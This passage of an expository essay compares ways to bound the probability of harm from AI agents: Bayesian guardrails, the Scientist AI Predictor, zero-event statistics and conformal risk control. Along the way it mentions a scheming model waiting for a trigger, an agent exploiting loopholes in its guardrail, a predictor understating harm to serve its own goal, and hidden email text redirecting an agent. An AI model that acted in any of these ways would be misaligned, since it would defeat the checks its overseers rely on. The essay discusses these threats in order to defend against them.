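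Estimating the probability of a bad output is even harder when the model interacts with the world. For example, a chatbot might be prompted with ten random words from the dictionary. According to the essay, probably no one could reliably estimate how likely it is to write at least a hundred words that end in a threat to kill the user, even without outside interaction. If the chatbot can search the web while it writes, that probability depends on what is on the web as well as on the weights, so the tester also needs a model of the internet.

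According to the essay, ARC usually replies that the estimates only need to be as good as what the model itself "knows", not accurate in an absolute sense. If the model has picked up a correlation between unkind and untrue prompts, the method should find it in the weights, and if the model has not, the estimates need not account for it. The essay calls this reasonable but raises two problems. The first is that the reply gives up on predicting how often ordinary misbehaviour will occur, because a model usually has no information about how often something will set it off. The second is that after a year at ARC, its author still could not explain what "what the model knows" means, except when a scheming model explicitly estimates the chance that its trigger will appear. Extracting that estimate is the older problem of extracting a belief that a model is hiding, and spreading probabilities over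 many inputs seems to help little with that.

The reply does hold for the purpose ARC cares about most, which is catching a model that plans to wait for a trigger. Such a model acts on its own expectation of meeting the trigger, even if that expectation is wrong, so a tester needs only the expectation to catch it. The reply does not hold for a file server operator who asks how many customers will lose data next year, because the model's estimate may be no better than the tester's.

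## The case for a guardrail that bounds harm in the world

The operator of that file server wants to know $h^*$, the chance that a given command will destroy something a customer needs. She has logs and a record of past accidents, but several theories about her servers may fit this data equally well and still predict different chances of harm from the next command. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, published in the proceedings of a 2025 conference on uncertainty in AI, Bengio and colleagues accept that nobody knows which theory is true. They look for an upper bound on the probability of harm under the true theory that can be computed from the data and the theories alone.

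Bengio had already described the simplest form of the idea in a February 2024 blog post, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*. An AI tracks every hypothesis that is plausible given the data, and it rejects an action if any of them predicts major harm. The correct hypothesis is among the plausible ones, so if it predicts major harm, the AI will reject the action.

Bengio thinks ordinary training offers no such protection because it settles on one hypothesis that fits the data and ignores the rest. Collecting more data may not help. For example, an operator may notice that servers with a certain monitoring tool rarely lose files. Perhaps the tool prevents losses, or perhaps careful administrators tend to install it. Both explanations fit her records however long she keeps them, but they predict different results if she installs the tool herself.

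### A committee with one correct member

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the problem with a committee of wise advisers. Each adviser has a theory of the world, and all the theories fit the available data equally well. One adviser has the correct theory, but nobody knows which adviser it is.

Suppose nine of ten advisers put the chance of harm from some action at 1%, and the tenth puts it at 95%. The equally weighted average is 10.4%, so a guardrail that applies a 20% threshold to the average allows the action. But if the tenth adviser has the correct theory, the true probability is 95%. A guardrail that uses the highest estimate blocks the action. As long as one of the advisers is right, the true probability cannot exceed the highest estimate.

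The highest estimate gives the operator a limit on the probability of harm that holds whichever of the ten theories is true. The average would be right in the long run if the true theory had been drawn at random, with equal chances for all ten, but her prior is a judgement and doesn't describe such a draw.

The drawback is that a single implausible theory that predicts disaster from every action can block every action. Bengio and colleagues therefore take into account each theory's posterior probability, which measures its plausibility, in two ways that depend on how the data arrive.

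### When the data are independent

Proposition 3.3 covers data that are independent draws from one fixed source. Write $h_\tau(x,y)$ for the probability of harm that theory $\tau$ gives to action $y$ in context $x$, so that the true theory $\tau^*$ gives $h^*(x,y)$. Multiply each theory's posterior by the harm it predicts, and let $\tilde\tau$ be the theory with the largest product:

$$\tilde\tau = \arg\max_\tau \; P(\tau \mid Z_{1:t})\; h_\tau(x,y),$$

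where $Z_{1:t}$ stands for the first $t$ observations. If the true theory has a positive prior and no two theories make identical predictions, there is some number $N$ such that, from the $N$th observation on,

$$h^*(x,y) \le h_{\tilde\tau}(x,y).$$

The bound holds because, with independent data, the posterior on the true theory tends to 1 and so eventually stays above any rival's. After that, a rival can have a larger product only if its probability of harm is higher than the true theory's. If no rival has a larger product, $\tilde\tau$ is the true theory and the two sides are equal.

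The engineer with the unfamiliar server gave 80% to theory A, which predicts a 10% chance of loss, and 20% to theory B, which predicts a 90% chance. Multiplying each theory's probability by its predicted chance of loss gives 0.08 for A and 0.18 for B, so the guardrail uses B's 90% even though A is four times as probable.

Now suppose that B is true, but the first two destructive commands do no damage, which has a 1% chance under B. The posterior on B drops to about 0.3%. The products become roughly 0.1 for A and 0.003 for B, so the guardrail's estimate falls to 10% while the true probability of harm is still 90%. This doesn't contradict the proposition, which guarantees only that such failures eventually stop and gives no value for $N$.

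The length of the wait depends on how much the theories' predictions differ. With each observation, the log posterior odds for the true theory against a rival grow, on average, by the relative entropy between them. If B is true, this is $0.9\ln 9 - 0.1\ln 9 \approx 1.76$, so the odds typically grow almost sixfold with every command. The operator waits longest when the harm is rare. If the true theory gave a loss rate of one in a thousand and its rival one in a million, for example, the same growth would take about 300 commands.

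### When each observation depends on the last

An agent that learns as it goes chooses each command based on the results of earlier ones, so its data are not independent, and the posterior on the true theory may never approach 1. Proposition 4.2 gives a weaker guarantee. For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior on the true theory never falls below $\delta$ times its prior.

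The reason lies in the reciprocal of that posterior. Suppose again that B is true. Its prior is 0.2, and the reciprocal is 5. The next destructive command causes loss with probability 0.9, which raises the posterior to 0.692 and lowers the reciprocal to 1.444. With probability 0.1 it does no damage, which cuts the posterior to 0.027 and raises the reciprocal to 37. The average reciprocal after the command is

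$$0.9 \times 1.444 + 0.1 \times 37 = 5,$$

exactly where it started. This is no accident of the numbers. If the true theory gives the next observation $z$ the probability $f^*(z)$, and all the theories together, weighted by their posteriors, give it $m(z)$, then observing $z$ multiplies the reciprocal by $m(z)/f^*(z)$. Averaged over what the true theory generates, this factor is

$$\sum_{z:\,f^*(z)>0} f^*(z)\,\frac{m(z)}{f^*(z)} \;=\; \sum_{z:\,f^*(z)>0} m(z) \;\le\; 1.$$

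Both $f^*$ and $m$ can depend on everything that has happened so far, so the argument never needs independence.

Bengio and colleagues compare the reciprocal of the posterior to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If such a stock had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its current price, an investor could profit on average by buying it and selling at that price. The chance is therefore at most 5%, which means the posterior has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below a twentieth of the prior.

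For the engineer's server, a twentieth of B's prior is 0.01. B's posterior falls that low only if harmless outcomes outnumber losses by two, and under B the chance that this ever happens is 1 in 81, or about 1.2%. That is well below the 5% limit, but Bengio and colleagues construct a case in which the chance almost equals the limit.

### How the plausible set works

If the true theory's posterior rarely becomes very small, a guardrail can safely ignore theories whose posteriors are very small. Bengio and colleagues rank theories from highest to lowest posterior. A theory belongs to the plausible set if its posterior is at least $\alpha$ times the sum of its own posterior and those of all theories ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest probability of harm that any theory in the set predicts.

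Suppose four theories have posteriors of 60%, 30%, 7% and 3%, and predict harm with probabilities of 1%, 5%, 90% and 99%, in that order.

| $\alpha$ | Posteriors of the theories in the set | Estimate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 60%, 30% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 60%, 30%, 7% | 90% |
| 0.02 | 60%, 30%, 7%, 3% | 99% |

The average over all four theories is about 11%. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the "most cautious plausible theory" gives a lower estimate than that, so taking a maximum is cautious only when $\alpha$ is small.

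Proposition 4.5 gives the size that $\alpha$ needs. If $\alpha < \delta\,P(\tau^*)$, where $P(\tau^*)$ is the prior on the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every step and for every action and context,

$$h^*(x,y) \;\le\; \max_{\tau \,\in\, \text{plausible set}} h_\tau(x,y).$$

This follows from Proposition 4.2. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior on the true theory stays at or above $\delta\,P(\tau^*)$, which is more than $\alpha$. Any theory with a posterior of at least $\alpha$ is in the set, because the sum in the definition is never more than 1. So the true theory is in the set, and the maximum includes its prediction.

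With 1,024 equally likely theories, each has a prior of $1/1024$, or about 0.00098. For $\delta = 0.05$, $\alpha$ must be below

$$0.05 \times \frac{1}{1024} \approx 0.000049.$$

At that setting, a theory can leave the set only after its posterior has fallen below a twentieth of its prior. In at least 95% of the histories that the true theory could generate, the estimate is not too low at any step. In the others it may be too low, and the proposition doesn't limit by how much.

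The condition is easy to check here because all the priors are equal. Bengio's blog post suggests a prior of about $2^{-L}$ for a theory that takes $L$ bits to describe. A true theory of 1,000 bits would then have a prior of about $10^{-301}$, and $\alpha$ would have to be below about $5 \times 10^{-303}$. Nobody knows $L$ for the true theory, so nobody knows how small $\alpha$ must be. With an $\alpha$ that small, the set would also contain many theories that predict disaster and are not yet improbable enough, given the data, to drop. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could help rule out the needlessly alarming theories.

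Proposition 4.3 gives another bound, which doesn't use the plausible set. It is the largest product of a theory's posterior and its predicted probability of harm, divided by $\delta\,P(\tau^*)$. With 1,024 theories, this division multiplies the product by more than 20,000. A theory with a posterior of 1% that predicts harm with probability 10% is then enough to raise the bound to about 20, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The plausible set gives a much better bound, but it is much harder to approximate than the posterior.

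A small $\alpha$ also helps when a command could corrupt the record of harm. Suppose the operator's data on lost files come from a log. One theory defines harm as a file being gone, and another defines it as the log recording a file as gone. While the log works, the two theories make the same predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio of their posteriors. Their predictions differ for a command that deletes a file and the log entry with it. If $\alpha$ is small enough to keep both theories in the set, the guardrail blocks that command. It has to block the first attempt, because if the command went through, the false log would count as evidence for the wrong theory.

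### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a bandit, a standard toy problem in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several arms and receives a random reward. Theirs has 10 arms, each with 10 features that are either on or off and visible to the agent. A hidden list determines which features count toward the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of listed features that are on for that arm, and each actual reward varies around that average with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible lists is a theory.

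The bandit explodes and ends the episode if a single reward exceeds a limit. Bengio and colleagues set the limit at about the average reward expected of the best arm. An arm whose average equals the limit explodes on half of its pulls, and an arm whose average is two points lower explodes on about 2.3% of them. The arms with the highest average rewards are thus the most dangerous, which imitates a business whose profits conflict with safety.

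An episode lasts at most 25 steps. At each step, the guardrail forbids every arm whose estimated chance of exploding is above a threshold $C$, and the agent picks among the rest, with a preference for arms that it expects to pay well. If the guardrail forbids every arm, the episode ends. They compared four guardrails, which differ only in the estimate:

- the "cheating" guardrail uses the probability under the true list;
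- the posterior predictive guardrail uses the average over all 1,024 theories;
- the Proposition 3.3 guardrail uses the theory with the largest product of posterior and predicted harm;
- the Proposition 4.5 guardrail uses the most pessimistic theory in the plausible set.

Over 10,000 episodes, the cheating guardrail brought deaths close to zero when $C$ was small enough. At $C = 0.1$ its agents often died, as expected when each of 25 steps may carry a 10% risk. Agents under the guardrail based on the average never died at small $C$, but at larger $C$ they died frequently and generally earned less than those under the cheating guardrail.

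The Proposition 4.5 guardrail's performance depended strongly on $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and deaths were frequent. The extra risk increased reward up to a point, but at $C = 0.1$ so many agents died early that reward began to fall. With $\alpha$ close to 0, it rejected almost every action, so there were few deaths and little reward. At intermediate values, it did about as well as the plain average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward, and sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward. The Proposition 3.3 guardrail was about as conservative as the Proposition 4.5 guardrail at low $\alpha$, although its proof did not apply because the data were not independent.

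The 95% guarantee requires an $\alpha$ below 0.00005, and at that setting the guardrail presumably rejects almost everything. At the settings where the agent could do useful work, the proposition guaranteed little or nothing, because its lower limit on how often the estimate is high enough, $1 - \alpha/P(\tau^*)$, falls to zero once $\alpha$ reaches $1/1024$.

A second test measured how often the estimates were high enough to bound the true probability of harm. The agent picked arms uniformly at random for another 10,000 episodes, with no guardrail and no deaths. For larger values of $\alpha$, the estimate exceeded the true probability far more often than the proposition guarantees, but this was because of the less dangerous arms. When Bengio and colleagues looked only at actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, they found that a large $\alpha$ usually led to an underestimate. A guardrail's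 estimates can therefore be high enough in most cases overall and still be too low for the dangerous actions it is meant to block.

The experiment was also easier for the guardrails than real-world conditions would be. The hidden list was always one of the 1,024 that the agent considered, and the agent knew exactly how rewards depend on the list and how much they vary, so the posterior used the right likelihood. The prior was also right, because the agent started from a uniform prior and the experimenters drew the list uniformly at random. With the right likelihood and prior, the plain average was perfectly calibrated. The random draw served as the lottery that the committee's operator lacks, which may be part of why averaging did so well.

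The experiment therefore measures how much reward the agent loses by being cautious when the world model is correct. It does not test a miscalibrated world model. Such a test would need, for instance, rewards that vary more than any of the 1,024 theories allows. Bengio and colleagues state that their bounds depend on the true theory having a positive prior.

### Replacing the exact posterior with a trained predictor

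A computer can calculate the exact posterior over 1,024 theories, but not over every theory about the real world. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to approximate the posterior. The approximation adds errors, and one open problem they name is that an agent could learn to exploit loopholes in the estimator.

In his blog post, Bengio sorts the network's errors by how dangerous they are. If the network rates an implausible theory as plausible, the guardrail becomes too cautious, which is tolerable. If it has the right theories but slightly wrong probabilities, more training can correct them, and the training error shows roughly how wide a safety margin to leave. The serious error is missing a plausible theory. The network gives such a theory almost no probability, so sampling from the network will hardly ever reveal the gap. Bengio proposes searching for theories more widely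 than the network would, and including theories that people have written down, above all in the scientific literature.

A network could also underestimate harm because it has acquired a goal that low estimates help it achieve. LawZero, a Montreal non-profit where Bengio is scientific director, addresses this possibility in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (July 2026). The paper describes a network called the Predictor, which takes a context $x$ and a statement $y$ and returns a probability $Q(y \mid x)$. Training aims to make this probability equal $P_n(y \mid x)$, the posterior probability of the statement given a prior and $n$ records of data. Bengio and colleagues require a training loss that is zero only if every answer equals $P_n$.

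LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain-language account of the project, uses an example to distinguish an output probability from a world-model probability. Given the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, the Predictor outputs 0.05, its estimate of the probability that the statement is true. A language model also computes probabilities when it reads that sentence, but they measure how likely each continuation of the text is, regardless of whether the sentence is true. The Predictor outputs its estimate directly, so nobody has to derive it by counting how often the model produces the word "rain".

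To get such answers from human text, LawZero rewrites the text before training. Measurements, the results of executed code and proven theorems enter the dataset as facts. Almost everything else enters as a statement somebody made, with its source and date. If a forum post claims that deleted files always go to the recycle bin, the dataset records only that a certain user wrote this in a certain year. Whether the claim is true becomes a hidden variable, and the Predictor has to estimate its probability from the rest of the data.

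When a record contains a claim, the training procedure must consider "the claim is true" as one possible explanation. Bengio and colleagues expect that facts will usually be the best explanation, because a single fact about the recycle bin can account for what thousands of people wrote about it. They present this as an assumption that still needs testing. They also specify what the rewriting must achieve but don't give an algorithm for it.

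The other main requirement is that training must never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict Brazil's results. He can become very accurate by predicting a defeat and then throwing the game. The Predictor may forecast the effects of its own answers if asked, but those effects must not influence its reward or the choice between versions of it.

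Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail has the Predictor estimate the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it isn't. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm too much. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system declines to answer.

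The 30% approximates an average over theories, weighted by their posteriors. The 2026 design therefore returns to the average that the committee example warned against, and relies on a strict threshold to make it cautious. A strict threshold can be enough. Suppose all ten advisers put the risk without the action at 1%. Their average of 10.4% with the action means the odds of harm rise more than elevenfold, so a guardrail that reacted to a doubling would block the action. But a correct minority of one in a million would barely move the average.

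### Why a dangerous predictor should be rare

The safety theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it, with the guardrail in place, would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a set limit compared with never answering. They sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by training loss and compare only Predictors within the same band. At every step of training,

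$$\Pr[\text{the Predictor is dangerous}] \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}} \cdot R_{\text{shell}}.$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks are still random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If at most one Predictor in a trillion is dangerous at the start and training multiplies this by at most 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one is at most one in a billion. Proving the theorem takes a few lines of algebra, but the bound's usefulness depends on whether the two quantities are small.

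The argument for a small share is that these harms require many wrong safety judgements that fit together. Bengio and colleagues describe a Predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 users, it might have to wrongly judge 100 critical turns safe for each user. If one Predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of Predictors that make all 10,000 is $0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$.

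The paper calls the figure illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the figure has no support without it. A Predictor that has learned one false generalisation, for example that users who make jokes are never in danger, will make thousands of errors in the same direction. If one Predictor in a hundred has learned it, the share of dangerous ones could be as high as one in a hundred. The paper's appendix concedes something similar in geometric terms, saying that dangerous Predictors can stop being rare if the harmful errors lie in directions along which networks can vary widely with little effect on the loss.

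The case for a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ rests on the rule against rewarding consequences. Under that rule, training could favour dangerous Predictors only if danger happened to correlate with something the optimiser responds to. This seems a reasonable answer to the fear of a scheming Predictor, and it's the most persuasive part of the paper. It is weaker against the joke example, because an optimiser could well favour a false generalisation that happens to fit the data.

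Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either quantity directly. They propose training many Predictors from independent random starts and searching for dangerous ones within narrow bands. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, though the claim would remain unproven if they found none.

Two further assumptions matter when the Predictor is used as a guardrail. The first is that the prior covers at least one correct causal model of the world, which the paper defends by letting models be programs of any length. The second is that a guardrail with perfect access to $P_n$ would keep the total harm within the limit. Checking each answer separately doesn't guarantee this, because many small risks can add up to a large one.

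### Whether honest mistakes are covered

*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the paper, lists three things that the argument does not cover by itself: deliberate misuse, "one-off honest mistakes", and larger agentic systems built on the Predictor. In the paper's section on scope, Bengio and colleagues word the second exclusion differently, as harms from "honest but uncoordinated mistakes due to lack of data or compute".

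"Uncoordinated" covers more than "one-off". Suppose the Predictor gives a 2% chance of loss to a command that causes loss 90% of the time on servers without snapshots. It will repeat this mistake on every such server, but the mistake isn't coordinated in the paper's sense because it serves no plan. Someone who reads only the announcement might think the argument covers this repeated error, but the paper's wording puts ordinary miscalibration of this kind out of scope.

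How much the theorem helps with this error depends on why the Predictor answers 2%. If the data support 90% and the Predictor answers 2% because it has had too little training, its answer differs from $P_n$, and such errors raise the training loss. If there are enough of them to cause the specified harm, the Predictor also meets the definition of dangerous, whatever caused the errors, and the theorem limits how likely training is to produce it. The strength of that limit depends on the strength of the argument that such Predictors are rare.

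The theorem gives no protection if the data themselves support a 2% probability of harm, because its definition of "dangerous" measures the rise in harm under $P_n$, not under the true probabilities. Suppose nearly all the servers in the dataset kept snapshots and nothing in the records marks the ones that didn't. A perfectly trained Predictor would answer 2%, with zero training loss. If the designers accept a 2% risk, the guardrail would allow the command and the files would be lost nine times out of ten, yet the Predictor would still count as safe.

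## The case for relying on observed outcomes

The operator whose perfectly trained Predictor outputs 2% can check that figure by listing the commands that received it and recording which ones lost files. If nine of the first ten did, she can conclude without a theory about snapshots that the figure is wrong for her servers, even if the training data supported it.

Many statisticians and safety engineers would make it a rule that claims about real-world harm rest on labelled outcomes, meaning cases in which somebody recorded whether harm occurred. These outcomes come from the same process that determines $h^*$, so a claim based on them can hold even when every available model is wrong.

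Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, made a version of this case for the software in aircraft and industrial plants. They argued that if engineers quantify the other risks of a system, they should also set a figure for the software, and someone must rigorously demonstrate that the software meets it. A proof of correctness is not enough, because it applies to a formal description of the product and its environment, and the real product and environment may differ from that description.

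### What a record without accidents supports

Suppose an action causes harm with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent trials. The probability of seeing no harm at all is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly $-3$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons for $n$ above 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations of a new kind without a serious complication can rule out only complication rates above 3%.

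A tester needs about 3 million harm-free trials to support a claim that the probability of harm is "below one in a million". (The limit of $3.7/n$ for Nazeri and colleagues' test is slightly higher because it came from a two-sided interval.) The rule requires that the trials are independent, that $p$ stays the same, and that somebody notices every harm. It doesn't depend on how the agent works.

To show that the agent's destructive commands cause loss less than 1% of the time, the operator needs to observe about 300 of them without a loss. If the agent issues one such command per 10,000 tasks, that takes about 3 million tasks. Three million is a small number in a laboratory, where Wu and Hilton could collect $2^{32}$ samples for their ground truth just by running more forward passes (runs of the network). Each trial of harm needs a server, a command and someone to find out whether a customer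 missed anything.

Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian version, which is no more optimistic. If an observer starts out ignorant of the failure rate and sees a program run for $t_0$ hours without failure, the probability that it runs for another $t$ hours without failure is $t_0/(t_0+t)$. The odds are therefore even only for a further period as long as the one already observed, so even odds on a billion hours require a billion hours of observation without failure.

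A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this isn't excessive, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA calculated that if a system's failure probability were $10^{-9}$ per ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies running side by side would take 114 years, on average, to produce the first failure.

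A strong prior would shorten the test, but the prior needs evidence too. A developer might point out that its earlier products all proved safe. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, if nothing is known beforehand, the expected probability that the next product also succeeds is $(n+1)/(n+2)$ after $n$ successes, which is 90% after eight. Even this assumes that the new product resembles the old ones. The rate of destructive behaviour that OpenAI measured rose about sixfold between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so a clean record for the older model would have been weak evidence about the newer one. The count has to start again with each release, and developers now release models every few months.

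Safety engineers disagree about how far software reliability can be quantified. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest safety level but also recognises how hard it is to show ultra-high reliability this way. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can put a number on reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Where they can, merely following a standard may make them miss chances to reduce risk. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that nobody could validate the most demanding requirements for complex software, and that engineering practice must account for this.

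The upper limit can also mislead people who use it as an estimate. Suppose a new agent has caused no losses in 1,000 tasks and an old one has caused two in the same number. The new agent's upper limit is 0.3% and the old agent's observed rate is 0.2%, so a manager who compares these figures will prefer the agent with the worse record. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing methods like this, and adds that the pessimism grows when people combine several such limits. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends being candid rather than conservative, with a prior that contains all the available information. This is good advice for choosing between two agents, but it helps less in a dispute about whether an agent is safe, because the two sides will usually disagree about the prior.

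### Correcting the guardrail's probabilities

The $3/n$ limit gives one number for a whole batch of commands. Recalibration uses labelled outcomes to correct a guardrail's probabilities, so different commands can still get different estimates.

Suppose the operator has outcomes for 400 commands, 100 at each of four probabilities the guardrail gave. The two standard methods would correct these probabilities as follows.

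| Guardrail's probability | Commands that lost files, out of 100 | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12 | 12% | 12% |
| 5% | 30 | 23% | 27% |
| 10% | 24 | 34% | 27% |
| 40% | 70 | 67% | 70% |

Platt scaling, named after the computer scientist John Platt, passes the guardrail's probability $p_\theta$ through an S-shaped curve with two adjustable constants:

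$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a z + b)}}, \qquad z = \ln\frac{p_\theta}{1-p_\theta}.$$

The operator chooses the $a$ and $b$ that make the observed outcomes most probable, here about 0.77 and 1.03. Fitting two constants requires few labels, but the fit is poor if the guardrail's errors don't follow a curve of this form.

Isotonic regression allows a correction curve of any shape, as long as a higher $p_\theta$ never leads to a lower corrected value. In the table, the 10% group lost files less often than the 5% group, so the method merges the two groups and gives both their combined frequency, 54 out of 200. Isotonic regression needs more data than Platt scaling. If the lowest group contains 50 commands and no losses, it gives exactly 0%, although 50 trials without a loss rule out only loss rates above about 6%.

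Neither method needs the world model to be even roughly right. But each converts a given probability to a single new one, so it can't distinguish between commands to which the guardrail gave the same probability. In the file case, recalibration could only raise the estimate from 2% to 30% for all machines, which would still be wrong for every one of them.

### A limit on average harm that survives a bad model

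Conformal risk control treats a model's probabilities only as scores, without adjusting them, and looks for a threshold that keeps the average harm below a chosen limit. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, and *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents that operate a phone.

In CORA, a model called the Guardian gives each proposed tap, swipe or text entry a risk score $s$ between 0 and 1. The system executes the action if $s$ is at most a threshold $\tau$, and otherwise passes it to a second model, which may ask the user to confirm or may abort. Let $\ell$ be 1 if executing the action is harmful and 0 if not. From $n$ labelled past actions and a limit $\alpha$, the system computes

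$$\hat\tau = \sup\left\{\tau : \frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i\,\mathbb{1}[s_i \le \tau] + 1\right) \le \alpha\right\}.$$

With 999 past actions and a limit of 1%, this is the highest threshold that would have let through at most nine harmful actions. The guarantee for the next action is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_{n+1}\,\mathbb{1}[s_{n+1} \le \hat\tau]\big] \le \alpha.$$

It requires the past actions and the next one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, and so are the cards in a shuffled deck, although they are not independent.

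Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose somebody already knew the outcome of the next action and chose the highest threshold that keeps the average loss over all 1,000 actions at or below 1%. By exchangeability, each of the 1,000 is equally likely to be the next one, so the next action's expected loss at that threshold is also at most 1%. The operator doesn't know the outcome, so she uses the "+1" in the formula to count it as the worst possible. Her threshold is therefore never higher than the imagined one, and a lower threshold never lets more harm through.

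The best argument for the outcome-based view is that the proof does not depend on where the scores come from. Feng and colleagues write that the limit holds "regardless of the model's raw calibration quality". A bad world model makes the guardrail block more useful actions but does not break the guarantee. Suppose 300 of the 999 past actions were harmful. If the scores rank them perfectly, the guardrail lets through all 699 harmless actions and nine harmful ones. If the scores are random, it lets through only about 30 actions, nine of them harmful, so it blocks about 97% of what the agent proposes.

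The 1% limit applies to actions that are both harmful and executed, as a share of all *proposed* actions. In the example with random scores, the limit therefore holds even though nine of the 30 executed actions (30%) were harmful. Feng and colleagues write that a setting of 1% ensures that on average at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, but their formula supports this only if the guardrail executes nearly every proposed action. Khosravi (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, distinguishes the two rates and offers a method that controls the harmful share of executed actions, which he calls selective risk.

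A second condition is that a stricter threshold never increases the harm. This can fail for a guardrail. If an agent has deleted the old copy of a database and the guardrail blocks the command that writes the new one, the block causes the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead requires stability, roughly that adding one case should change the chosen threshold's performance very little.

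### Averages that hide the dangerous cases

The guarantee is an average over cases. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes explicit that it is also an average over possible sets of past data. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 labelled images to set a threshold for software that outlines polyps in the gut, so that it would miss no more than 10% of polyp pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share missed averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The limit held on average, but the measured share must have exceeded 10% in many of the splits.

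For agents, a more important problem is that harm can concentrate in a few cases. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks in which hidden text in an email or web page changes what an agent does. It examines each field in the commands the agent sends to tools, such as the recipient and the body of an email. Destination fields, which determine where an action goes, such as a recipient or a payment account, made up about 12% of all fields. If every violation falls on destination fields, a 1% limit on violations across all fields permits a rate of $1\%/0.12$, or about 8%, on them. In one benchmark with a 10% limit, the overall violation rate was only 2.9%, but the guardrail let through every attacked destination field.

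Rahman and colleagues respond by calibrating a separate threshold for each type of field. This worked for the 12%, with violations between 0.0% and 0.3% across six models, against a limit of 1%. But it lowered the utility score to between 9.4% and 14.9%, even though the detector in that comparison could read the attacker's text.

The remedy also has too little data where the stakes are highest. With $n$ calibration fields, the formula for $\hat\tau$ can't certify any limit below $1/(n+1)$, because the "+1" alone would exceed it. The calibration sets held only 0 to 22 fields containing passwords or other credentials. The lowest limit that could be certified for these fields averaged 6.7% for the model with the most of them and 63.6% for the model with the fewest. Rahman and colleagues pool such fields with other high-risk ones, which brings back some of the averaging. They state that they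 certify rates over populations of fields, not the safety of any single command.

A guardrail has to decide about one command, so relying on a group average seems a serious limitation. The reply is that every probability, including $h^*$, is relative to some description of the case, and that finer groups with more labels bring the average closer to the individual command. The number of labels determines how fine the groups can be. At a limit of one in a million, each group needs at least 999,999 labelled cases.

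### When the next case differs from the past ones

Exchangeability fails if the operator switches off snapshots on the first of the month, because later commands are then more dangerous than earlier ones. It also fails because agents respond to what happens, so a guardrail that blocks a command changes what the agent proposes next.

Some changes are easy to correct for. If full-access machines make up 25% of the old cases and 50% of the new ones, the operator can weight each old case from such a machine by 2 and each sandboxed case by 2/3. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the limit still holds with the right weights, and Feng and colleagues propose weighting phone data by how often people use each app. Weighting works only if each kind of case still causes harm as often as before. It doesn't help when the snapshots disappear, because the commands look the same and only their consequences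 have changed.

*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the method to changes that nobody can describe in advance. Angelopoulos and colleagues calculate how much the original guarantee can weaken, using the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Their bound adds up this distance over all the past cases, so with 999 of them even a distance of 0.001 makes it useless. If the past cases are independent draws from one source and the new case is independent of them, a simpler argument shows that the expected loss can rise by no more than a single such distance. For example, if 5% of new commands run on a kind of server that is absent from the old data, a 1% limit becomes at most 6%. This limit is still informative, but the operator has to know the 5% figure to calculate it.

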